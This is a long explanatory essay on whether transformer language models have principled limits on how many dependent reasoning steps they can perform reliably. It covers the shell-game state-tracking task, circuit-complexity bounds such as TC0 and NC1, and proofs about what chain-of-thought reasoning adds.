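# Are there principled limits on how many reasoning steps AI models can perform reliably?

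## What a reasoning step is, and what reliability over many steps means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Many problems people give these models, such as long calculations, proofs and computer programs, need a sequence of steps in which each step uses the result of an earlier one. To find out how many steps a model can manage, complexity theorists prove what a network of a given shape can and cannot compute, however it is trained, while experimenters give trained models longer and longer problems and count how often the answer is right. The two groups often mean different things by "limit".

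The shell game is small enough to show most of what is at stake. In the version that *MET-Bench* (2025) uses to test models, a ball sits under one of three cups, and each line of text names two cups that change places. Here is a game of eight swaps in which the ball starts under cup 1:

| Swap | 1–2 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball afterwards | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

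A reasoning step is one operation that needs the result of an earlier one, so each entry in the bottom row after the first takes one step. This is a state tracking problem, meaning that it has a state (where the ball is) and a series of updates that change it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks such problems by analogy with programming, from those that set a variable once and never change it to those that let two variables swap values, as the cups do, which are the hardest.

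### The forward pass and the chain of thought

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design whose parts *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes in detail. The input text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "1", "swap" and "2" might be three of them. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its place in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position first collects information from other positions through attention. It scores how relevant each of them is, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted sum of what they hold. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A small feed-forward network then reworks the vector at each position separately. After the last layer,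 the vector at the final position determines the next token.

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, from input to next token. The designers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so a forward pass over eight swaps uses as many layers as one over eight thousand. A longer list makes the computation wider, because there are more positions to process, but not deeper.

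If the model has to name the ball's cup immediately, it has to track every swap in a single pass. It can instead write out intermediate steps before answering. A transformer appends each token it generates to its input and reads the whole text on the next pass, so it can write "after swap 1, cup 2", then "after swap 2, cup 3", and so on. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Each new line depends only on the last cup written down and the next swap, so the work per line stays small however long the game lasts.

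Writing out intermediate steps can greatly improve accuracy. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested a 27-billion-parameter model on a version of the game with five items, where every event can rearrange any of them. After only two events, the model was right in 3 of 100 cases when it answered without visible reasoning and in 96 of 100 when it wrote out intermediate steps.

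Tokens are a poor measure of steps, though. On sequences of 8 to 32 events, that same model wrote roughly 230 to 250 tokens per event. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model from Anthropic, used a median of 27,661 reasoning tokens on lists of 1,000 plain swaps, or about 28 per swap. Any comparison of how many steps two models can do therefore depends on what is counted as a step.

### Circuits, and two ways to combine eight swaps

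Theorists study the forward pass by comparing it to a circuit, which is a network of gates without loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes a simple function of its inputs (AND, OR, NOT, or a majority vote), and the last gate outputs the answer. A circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so theorists consider families of circuits, one for each length, and ask how size and depth grow with input length. A family has constant depth if the depth is the same at every input length. Transformers resemble such families because a fixed stack of layers also amounts to a fixed number of stages, each of which processes the whole input in parallel.

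Size measures the total work, and depth measures how much of it must be done in sequence. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. Many easy puzzles and one hard puzzle may take the same total effort, but extra helpers speed up only the easy puzzles, which can be solved in parallel. The hard puzzle is serial work because its blanks depend on one another, so most of the helpers would have to wait.

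It is not always obvious which sort of work a problem involves. Suppose someone wants to know what the eight swaps in the table do taken together. The natural method goes from left to right: combine the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, fold in the third, then the fourth, and so on. That takes seven operations, and each has to wait for the one before it. (Following the ball itself takes eight look-ups, since the first swap also has to act on the starting position.)

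But neighbouring swaps can also be combined in pairs. Swap 1–2 followed by swap 2–3 moves whatever is under cup 1 to position 3, from 2 to 1, and from 3 to 2. A helper can work this out without knowing where the ball is or what the other six swaps do. So four helpers can merge the four pairs at the same time, then two helpers merge the four results, and one merges the last two. This again takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 operations, but only three rounds. Drawn as circuits with one box per merge, both methods have size 7, but the step-by-step method has depth 7 and the pairwise method has depth 3. In this game the last four swaps cancel out, which someone watching only the ball could not have known. The full list moves the contents of cup 1 to position 2, in agreement with the table.

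The pairwise method works because composition is associative, which means the swaps can be grouped in any way as long as their order is kept. For *n* swaps, the left-to-right method needs *n* − 1 operations in a row, while the pairwise method needs log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. For a thousand swaps, that is 999 operations compared with ten rounds. But every intermediate result in the pairwise method has to record where each cup goes, not only the cup with the ball.

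Trained models seem to find the pairwise method on their own. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to compose rearrangements. They overwrote parts of the internal activations to see which ones the answer depended on, and trained simple classifiers to read the current state from each layer. The models merged neighbouring stretches, in some cases after a shortcut that narrowed down the possible answers. The researchers found no evidence that a model went through the swaps one at a time inside the network. In the plain pairwise method, the stretch each position covers doubles with every layer, so ten layers cover 1,024 swaps, and a longer list needs more layers or a better method.

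The number of steps a problem takes depends on the method used to solve it, so the useful measure is the smallest serial depth that any reasonably sized method can achieve. For some problems, theorists doubt that any method can save many steps. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no circuits of polynomial size solve it with a depth that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input length. One of their examples is Rule 110, in which a row of cells is repeatedly updated by eight fixed rules. As far as anyone knows, computing a distant row in general requires working through the rows before it. It is widely believed, but not proven, that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial.

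The shell game is not inherently serial by this definition, because logarithmic depth is enough. Constant depth is also enough for two or three cups, but probably not for five or more. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, proved that tracking five or more identical objects is among the hardest problems in the class NC1. A constant-depth solution would make NC1 equal to a smaller class, TC0, and most theorists think the two are different.

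### Four meanings of "limit"

A claim that a model cannot do more than a certain number of steps may be about its expressive power, learnability, reliability, memory, or cost.

Expressive power is what a network of a given design could compute if someone could choose all its weights. In the two-cup game, every swap moves the ball, so its final place depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, a problem known as parity. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* includes a construction that solves parity with eight layers for lists of any length, in an idealised transformer whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the input.

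Learnability is whether training finds weights that perform the task. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on parity, and the networks failed to fit even their training examples, which the researchers attribute to a failure of optimisation. They also compared seven theories of what transformers can do on a suite of 19 tasks. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy, which tend to rest on hand-built constructions that training may never find. Li and colleagues' models did learn to use parity as a shortcut, but their training required a correct state after every rearrangement, and that richer signal may well explain the difference.

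It would be a mistake to attribute the poor result on two events without visible reasoning to circuit depth. Five items have 120 possible arrangements, so all the right answers for two events fit in a table of 120 by 120 entries, which a fixed network of the model's size has plenty of room to store. Lee argues more cautiously that a theorem about arbitrarily long inputs does not establish why a model errs on short ones.

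Reliability is how often a given trained model successfully completes a whole run. Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Step accuracy is the probability that a single step is correct, given a correct state before it, though the paper's measurements also count correct updates to a state that was already wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs without any mistakes, and horizon length is the number of steps at which that share falls to a stated level, usually 50%. If a model gets 99% of steps right and its errors are independent, about 37% of hundred-step runs contain no mistakes. The paper also separates planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). In the shell game, the list of swaps is the plan, so the model only has to execute it.

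Counting mistakes is stricter than counting wrong answers, because some mistakes don't change the answer. A player who overlooks the fifth swap in the table, and gets everything else right, ends at cup 3 instead of cup 2. A player who overlooks the sixth still ends at cup 2, because the ball was under cup 3 while the other two cups changed places. Some mistakes are also errors of perception rather than reasoning. When Liu and Lee showed the game on video, the models they tested did little better than chance, and some of the stronger ones wrote out sequences of swaps that had never happened, then reasoned correctly from them. Text versions of the game avoid most of these perception errors.

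Results from Lee's 27-billion-parameter model illustrate a reliability problem. With written reasoning, the model solved every case at 8, 16 and 32 events. It got the full sequence of states right in 23 of 25 cases at 64 events, 6 of 8 at 128, and 1 of 4 at 256. These samples are small, but a model without a workable method would be unlikely to solve 6 of 8 cases at 128 events.

Memory and cost can stop a run that is otherwise going well. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks with very long inputs, described 100 tables with five cups each and asked about the balls on only one table. One tested model, Qwen 3.5 30B, wrote out the swaps one by one and reached its output limit at swap 817. Swaps at the other 99 tables could not affect the answer, so a better organised run would have skipped nearly all the swaps. Even when the output limit is high enough, the steps take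 time and money. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved all five of Lee's 1,000-swap lists by reasoning alone, at an average cost of 33 US cents and a median time of 136 seconds per list.

### The puzzle

The theory and the practice look hard to reconcile. A single forward pass is provably shallow, and the way errors compound over steps suggests that even small error rates ruin long chains. Yet in late 2026 models finish long pieces of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Models also produce long mathematical proofs that pass a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step and rejects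 the whole proof if any step fails.

A week of programming surely contains more than a hundred steps that depend on earlier ones. Errors may have become extremely rare, or models may notice and repair many of them along the way. Much of the work may also be less serial than it looks, as with the eight swaps. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the gains are strongest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, and that METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Automatic checks make it easier to train a model by rewarding success, and they also let a model catch its own mistakes before they spread while it works. We can't separate these two effects from the pattern of successes alone.

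## Proofs about what a transformer can compute before it writes anything

A model that must answer immediately has only one forward pass. Complexity theorists prove limits on that pass by finding a class of circuits that can simulate every transformer of a given kind. If a problem is outside that class, those transformers cannot solve it, at least on long enough inputs.

### AC0, TC0 and NC1

Most of these proofs involve three classes of problems, each defined by the kind of circuit that can solve them. In all three, the circuits have polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The classes differ in how deep the circuits are and which gates they use.

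AC0 circuits have constant depth and use NOT gates, along with AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs. TC0 circuits also have constant depth, but they can use threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) *k* of their inputs are 1. A majority gate is a threshold gate where *k* is just over half the number of inputs. NC1 circuits have two-input gates, and their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

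Parity, the problem behind the two-cup game, is in TC0 but not in AC0. If 1 stands for a line that swaps the cups and 0 for a line that leaves them alone, the problem is to decide whether the number of ones is odd. For each odd *k*, one threshold gate can check that there are at least *k* ones, another that there are at most *k*, and an AND gate combines the two. A final OR gate outputs 1 if any of the AND gates does. Eight lines take 13 gates in three stages. Eight thousand lines need many more gates but still only three stages. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that AC0 circuits can't compute parity, roughly because they can't count.

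TC0 lies inside NC1, since a tree of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can compute a threshold gate. NC1 lies inside L, the problems a computer can solve with working memory that grows only logarithmically, and L lies inside P, the problems it can solve in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that any class in this chain is smaller than the next. Even TC0 = P remains possible, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note.

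### Turning a forward pass into a circuit

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) studies a simplified transformer with hard attention, in which each position reads only from the single position with the highest score. It proves that fixing part of the input in the right way makes the output depend on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols. Parity depends on every symbol, so a hard-attention transformer can't compute it at every length. Later work showed that these transformers can compute only functions in AC0.

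Real models use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions, so they can count to some extent. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a weaker limit that covers these models. Its main assumption is that every intermediate value in the network, including the vector at each position, fits into *c* log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of tokens and *c* is a constant. The proof constructs a circuit that reproduces the network layer by layer.

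Under this assumption, lookup tables can replace most of the network. A function of *b* input bits has 2^*b* possible inputs, and a circuit of depth 3 can store all the answers. NOT gates negate input bits, an AND gate for each row of the table detects when the input matches that row, and an OR gate for each output bit combines the rows where that bit is 1. If *b* is *c* log₂ *n*, the table has *n*^*c* rows, which is polynomial in *n*. For a thousand tokens and *c* = 1, that means ten bits and about a thousand rows. If the vectors could have *n* bits, the table would need 2^*n* rows and the proof would fail.

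One layer then takes five stages:

1. Tables compute the attention score for every pair of positions, all at the same time.
2. For each position, a circuit adds up the scores to find the total by which to divide them.
3. More tables divide each score by that total and multiply the result by the vector it applies to.
4. A second round of addition produces the weighted sum.
5. A last set of tables does the work of the feed-forward network.

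The three sets of tables have depth 3 each. Adding *n* numbers is the only part that needs threshold gates, since it amounts to counting, and its circuit also has a constant depth, *a*. The addition is approximate because it drops terms that are too small to register, as an ordinary computer does. Each layer therefore has depth 9 + 2*a*. Encoding the tokens adds 3, so a network with *d* layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*a*)*d*. This depth does not depend on the input length, so the whole network is in TC0.

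Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this shallowness is a consequence of parallelism, and they expect any equally parallel design to have similar limits. The same parallelism lets developers train transformers at great scale, because the model can process every position at the same time. Merrill and Sabharwal also say the restriction might help by narrowing the range of functions that training has to search, but they have no evidence for this.

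### Which assumptions matter

The class depends on the kind of attention and on numerical precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results for transformers that answer without a chain of thought:

| Attention | Precision | Contained in |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, reading one position | Any rational numbers | AC0 |
| Soft, or an equal average over the top-scoring positions | A fixed number of bits | AC0 |
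| Soft, or an equal average over the top-scoring positions | A number of bits proportional to log *n* | TC0 |

The middle row is odd because real models have fixed precision, often 16 bits per number. Strictly speaking, that puts them in the weaker class, which can't even take a majority vote for inputs of every length. This is because a position that attends equally to *n* others gives each a weight of 1/*n*, and with a fixed number of bits that weight rounds to zero once *n* is large enough. Most theorists prefer logarithmic precision because it is just enough to write down a position's number in the text and makes comparisons between designs more informative.

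More precision doesn't necessarily remove the limit. Chiang (2025), in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, showed that soft-attention transformers stay in TC0 even if their numbers have polynomially many bits. Some early papers proved that transformers can simulate any computer, but they assumed infinite precision and a network that runs for many steps.

A further condition, uniformity, requires that a single algorithm can generate the circuit for any input length. Without it, the circuits for different lengths can be unrelated, and a family of circuits can "solve" problems that no algorithm solves. For example, suppose the input is a string of *n* ones and the question is whether the *n*th computer program ever halts. For each *n*, there is a trivial circuit with the right answer wired in, but no algorithm can generate the whole family. Merrill and Sabharwal rule this out by showing that a machine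 with logarithmic memory can print the circuit for any given length, so the result can be compared with ordinary classes like L and P.

The containment in TC0 is close to the best possible. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with the input. So the problems a forward pass can't solve are roughly those outside TC0.

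### Why five cups are harder than four

The best-known candidate is composing rearrangements of five objects, which David Barrington proved to be NC1-complete in the 1980s. This means that the problem is in NC1 and that every other problem in NC1 can be translated into it. The pairwise method for the shell game already shows the first part. The second is more surprising, because it means that tracking five cups through a long enough list of moves can evaluate any logical formula.

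The trick is a way to compute AND by moving cups. Let move A shift every ball one cup along, with the ball in cup 5 going to cup 1. Let move B send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Now do A, then B, then undo A, then undo B:

| Ball starts in | After A | After B | After undoing A | After undoing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
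| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Every ball ends in a different cup from the one it started in. Now suppose a player does and undoes A only if some statement *x* is true, and does and undoes B only if *y* is true. If *x* is false, the player does B and then immediately undoes it, so every ball ends where it started. The same happens with A if *y* is false. So the balls end in different cups only if *x* and *y* are both true, and checking where any one ball ends up is enough to tell whether they are.

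For NOT, the player adds one more move that reverses the final pattern, so the balls return to their places if the statement was true and move if it was false. AND and NOT are enough to build any formula. To nest one formula inside another, the player replaces "do A" with a list of moves that has the effect of A only if the inner formula is true. The moves all cycle through the five cups, so relabelling the cups turns any move into any other. Each level of nesting makes the list about four times longer, so a circuit of depth log₂ *n* becomes a list of about *n*² moves, which is still polynomial. Each move can be made from four swaps, so lists of swaps are just as hard.

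The trick fails with four or fewer cups. Two cups allow only one kind of swap, so doing and undoing always cancel. With three or four cups, the first level can leave some cups out of place, but after at most three levels of nesting every cup is back where it started. Constant-depth threshold circuits can handle all of these cases.

So no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can track five cups at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal list more tasks that these transformers cannot do, under weaker assumptions. If TC0 is smaller than P, no such transformer can always solve systems of linear equalities correctly, or always decide whether a given grammar generates a given sentence. If TC0 is smaller than NP, no such transformer can always decide whether a logical formula has a solution.

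Being right only most of the time wouldn't help a transformer get around this limit much in the case of the cups. A player can disguise any list of moves by inserting a random rearrangement after each move and its reversal before the next one, then merging each move with the rearrangements beside it. The disguised list looks completely random, but the player can work out the original list's result from its result. A method that gave the right full arrangement on 90% of random lists could therefore solve any particular list, by trying several disguises and taking a majority vote.

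### What extra layers buy

The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, and letting that number grow slowly with input length is enough to avoid the limit. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied finite automata, machines with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. They showed that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can simulate any finite automaton, and that constant depth is enough for surprisingly many of them. Trained networks did find these shallow solutions, but the solutions were brittle when the inputs changed.

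In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal obtained the logarithmic result with a more realistic design that repeats the same block of layers more times for longer inputs. The same depth also solves graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a list of links contains a path from one point to another. The network first finds which points are within one link of each other, then two, four, eight and so on, so a path of a thousand links takes ten rounds. Fixed-depth transformers can't do this at every length unless TC0 equals L. Letting them write a logarithmic number of intermediate tokens would not be enough either, because they would remain in TC0.

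The doubling works only if a stretch of steps has a short summary. For five cups, the summary is five numbers, one for each possible starting place. For a program with ten bits of memory, it is a table of 1,024 entries, and with a hundred bits the table would have about 10³⁰ entries. Merging neighbouring stretches therefore doesn't help with a problem like Rule 110, where the summary would have to cover every possible row of cells.

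### State-space models

State-space models are an alternative to transformers that carry a fixed-size vector, the state, from one token to the next. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that common versions are in TC0 too, even though carrying a state seems to be what the shell game needs.

The reason is that these models update the state at each token only by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a term for the new token. The final state is therefore a weighted sum over all the tokens, which a shallow circuit can compute in parallel. In Mamba, a well-known design, the matrix can vary from token to token, but it is diagonal, so it scales each number in the state separately and can't move a value from one place to another. The paper shows that a design in which each token selects a full matrix can track the cups, because that matrix can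 perform the rearrangement.

### Limits that need no conjecture

All the limits for five cups depend on TC0 and NC1 being different. Other researchers have proved limits without this assumption by counting how much information can pass through a layer.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) examines function composition. For example, a text lists everyone's mother, then every woman's own mother, and the model must name one person's maternal grandmother. With one attention layer, the final position has to collect the answer in a single round, before the mother has been identified. It receives a weighted sum from the second list, and that sum has to be useful whichever entry is needed. Each of the *H* attention heads passes on *m* numbers, plus one to keep track of the weights, at *p* bits per number, so the second list can contribute at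 most *H*(*m* + 1)*p* bits. Describing a full list of *n* entries takes about *n* log₂ *n* bits. If *H*(*m* + 1)*p* is smaller than that, the layer must get some questions wrong.

For a layer with 100 heads, each passing on 128 numbers of 16 bits, the first quantity is about 206,000 bits, so the argument applies to lists of more than roughly 15,000 people. Adding a second layer removes the obstacle, because the first layer can find the mother and the second can look up her entry.

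Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended this idea to deeper networks in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer*. They proved that for a text-generating transformer with any fixed number of layers *L* to compose *L* functions in sequence, the size of its vectors or the number of its heads must grow polynomially with the length of the input. With one more layer, these can be exponentially smaller. The proof relies on each position being able to read only what comes before it. Kolaitis and Sengupta write that a similar bound without that restriction would imply new lower bounds for a family of constant-depth circuits, which would be a technical breakthrough.

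There is also an unconditional result for a much harder problem, computing the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. Merrill and Sabharwal mention Eric Allender's 1999 proof that TC0 circuits can't compute the permanent if they satisfy a stricter version of uniformity. Chiang's theorem puts transformers in that stricter class, so no fixed-depth transformer the theorem covers can compute permanents of every size.

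### Where the conjectures stand

No one had proved that TC0 differs from NC1 as of 10 August 2026, when the maintainers of an online tracker of open problems last checked their entry *TC0 wires*. Theorists can prove far less than they believe. The best relevant bound is for parity, which is in TC0 anyway. To compute parity on *n* inputs, a threshold circuit of depth *d* needs about *n*^(1 + 2.41^−*d*) wires, or connections between gates. For a million inputs at depth 10, ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.2% more wires than inputs.

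The separation would follow from a slightly better bound, if someone proved the same formula for an NC1-complete problem with every number above 1 in place of 2.41. A known barrier is that TC0 circuits can apparently compute functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. The most common style of lower-bound proof would provide such a test, so a proof of the separation would have to work differently.

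AI systems have settled many related questions since August, but apparently not this one. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought the field closer to settling P versus NP. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which Claude compiled for Fortnow as an index of the theory results, lists no separation of TC0 from NC1 among its titles. One manuscript shows that randomness gives logarithmic-memory computation no extra power, but this doesn't change what is known about how L compares with TC0 or P.

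In November an OpenAI model also proved that general Boolean circuits need more than a linear number of gates to check whether all items on a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, gives the bound as *n* times a power of log *n* and describes it as the first of its kind. This bound can't separate the two classes either, because a circuit can compare all pairs of items at the same time, which puts the problem in AC0.

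On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The result concerns algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers, and it doesn't carry over to Boolean circuits. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's version shows that algebraic circuits computing the permanent of an *n* by *n* matrix must have size at least 2 to the power (log *n*)^(4/3), up to a constant in the exponent, which grows faster than any polynomial.

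Fortnow answers in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. An algebraic circuit has to build the permanent as a polynomial, while a Boolean circuit can work on the individual bits of the numbers in any way that gives the right answer. As Fortnow points out, deciding whether even a very shallow Boolean circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, but a fast randomised test can decide whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero. A Boolean version of the theorem would also concern much larger classes than TC0 and NC1. It would show that circuits of depth about (log *n*)² can't count the solutions of NP problems, but would leave open whether logarithmic depth is stronger than constant depth.

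The exponential-time hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with *n* variables, takes time exponential in *n*. An OpenAI model refuted it in October, along with a stronger version known as SETH, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The limits on what a forward pass can compute don't depend on either hypothesis. The new 3-SAT algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so it doesn't put 3-SAT in P, let alone TC0. Some other results about transformers did rely on SETH, notably a 2022 argument by Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde that computing attention takes roughly quadratic time. That argument no longer has support, though, as Fortnow points out, a statement can be true even if the hypothesis used to prove it is false.

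The failure of these hypotheses should perhaps slightly lower confidence that TC0 and NC1 differ. After AI systems refuted another hypothesis, about how fast a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) published a two-year-old draft asking why anyone believed it. Almost the only reason the draft gave was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method. It described P ≠ NP as more convincing, because a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. The case for TC0 ≠ NC1 resembles the case for P ≠ NP, because if constant depth is enough for five cups, it is enough for every problem in NC1. But TC0 has surprised people before. It took decades to establish that it contains integer division.

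### Why the proofs give no number of steps

A proof that TC0 and NC1 are different would show that every fixed-depth transformer fails to follow swaps at some length, but nobody could use it to work out how many swaps a particular model can follow. That length could be eight or eight trillion. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their negative results apply to large enough inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve the same problems on small ones.

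The connection is loose for models of realistic size. Suppose a model represents each token with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, or 65,536 bits in total. For a text of a million tokens, log₂ *n* is about 20, so the constant *c* in the proof must be about 3,300, and the lookup tables in the simulating circuit have at least *n*^3,300 rows. The number of rows is polynomial in *n*, as the theorem requires, but no physical device could contain such a circuit. Chen, Peng and Wu's bound also weakens so quickly as layers are added that it places no practical limit on networks with dozens of them.

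Depth should not be the problem for the cups task at any length that people actually test. Even if each round of merging took four layers, an 80-layer network could fit 20 rounds, enough for about a million swaps. When a model of that size names the wrong cup after ten swaps, the cause is more likely its training than the TC0 limit.

Depth could matter much sooner for inherently serial problems. An 80-layer network may well run out of layers after about 80 steps. But this is a guess based on the lack of better methods. One layer can sometimes perform several steps by looking up their combined result, and nobody has proved how many steps a layer can combine this way.

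## Proofs about what written reasoning adds, and how many steps it needs

The limits on a single forward pass don't carry over to a model that writes before it answers, because each token it writes starts a new pass. Writing *T* tokens allows the longest chain of dependent operations to be about *T* times as long as in one pass. For an 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens, that is about 80,000 layers instead of 80.

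A model can pass a result from a higher layer back to a lower one only by writing a token. Layer 40 can use what earlier positions computed in the layers below it, but not what they computed at layer 60. Once the model has turned its final vector into a token and added that token to the text, even layer 1 can use the result. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the 4,096-number vector from the earlier example holds 65,536 bits.

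### Simulating a machine, one token per step

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton by writing one state per token, much as a player in a shell game might write down which cup hides the ball after each swap. At each step, the transformer reads the previous state from the token it has just written and uses attention to retrieve the next input symbol. Its feed-forward network then looks up the new state in the automaton's transition table.

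The difficult part is fetching the right symbol from a text of any length. Attention computes averages, so the network gets position numbers as fractions, and the denominator depends on where in the text it computes them. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by turning a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*) into the vector (*x*, *y*, −*x*, −*y*) and scaling it to length 1. The pair (8/20, 1/20) then gives the same vector as (8/50, 1/50), because both vectors are scaled from multiples of (8, 1, −8, −1). The vectors for two position numbers have an inner product of exactly 1 only if the numbers are equal, so attention can pick out the exact match. For positions 1,000 and 1,001, the inner product is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1, and detecting the difference takes about 40 bits. The proof therefore lets numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

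A Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, also has a tape that it can write on and return to later. A transformer can't overwrite its text, so it keeps a log of changes instead. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Suppose the machine starts at cell 0, writes *a* and moves right, writes *b* and moves right, then writes *c* and moves left. To find what the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the moves (1 + 1 − 1 = 1), looks for the most recent step that began at cell 1, and finds *b*. The transformer writes one token per step of the machine.

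The construction assumes a slightly idealised transformer in which attention averages over the top-scoring positions, a position can't attend to itself, and the network can normalise a chosen part of a vector instead of all of it.

### What longer chains add

If *t* is the number of tokens a transformer may write on an input of length *n*, Merrill and Sabharwal show that it can solve every problem a Turing machine solves in *t* steps. They also prove two upper limits. An ordinary computer can reproduce the whole run in about (*n* + *t*)² operations, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each of the *n* + *t* positions looks at no more than *n* + *t* others. The computer can also manage with about *t* + log *n* memory, if it stores only the written tokens and recomputes everything else. These limits, which don't depend on the idealisations, produce a hierarchy:

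| Tokens written | What the transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Parity, but not five cups |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L | Still not whether a path connects two points in a directed graph |
| About *n* | Every problem a finite automaton can solve, and anything else a Turing machine does in linear time | Five cups |
| About *n*² | Anything a Turing machine does in quadratic time | Paths in a directed graph |
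| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P | Systems of linear equalities |

The negative examples depend on standard conjectures, such as TC0 ≠ NC1 for the cups example. Linear chains can't handle every context-free grammar, the kind that describes nested brackets, unless all such grammars can be parsed in roughly quadratic time.

Logarithmic chains add so little because a circuit can try all of them at once. A chain of ten one-bit tokens has 1,024 possible versions. A circuit can check every version in parallel, testing whether the transformer would have written each token after the ones before it, and use the answer from the one that passes. A chain of *c* log₂ *n* such tokens has *n*^*c* versions, which is still a polynomial number. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that logarithmic chains stay inside TC0, which improves on the bound in the table. Merrill and Sabharwal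 had not found any concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic chain helps.

No polynomial-length chain can solve NP-hard problems unless P = NP. That limit disappears if the chain can be any length. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 theorem by Jiang, Hahn, Zetzsche and Lin that transformers with ordinary soft attention and logarithmic precision can then simulate any Turing machine. So these proofs don't cap the number of steps a model can perform once it can write, and only show how many tokens those steps require.

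### One token per gate

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can simulate any circuit of *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, each the output of one gate. The vector that marks each position in the text stores the type of the next gate and the positions of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, the feed-forward network computes the gate, and the new token makes the result available to later gates. The number of tokens doesn't depend on the circuit's depth, so a million gates take a million tokens whether they form a single line or a shallow tree.

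The fixed precision is closer to that of real models than Merrill and Sabharwal's assumption is. However, the position vectors contain the circuit, so each input length needs its own transformer, and there need not be a single algorithm that produces them all.

Larger vectors let a model compute more per token. Li and colleagues show that if vector size can grow polynomially with input length and precision can grow logarithmically, each token can perform the computation of a constant-depth threshold circuit, but no more. This makes precise the claim that *T* tokens multiply the serial depth by *T*.

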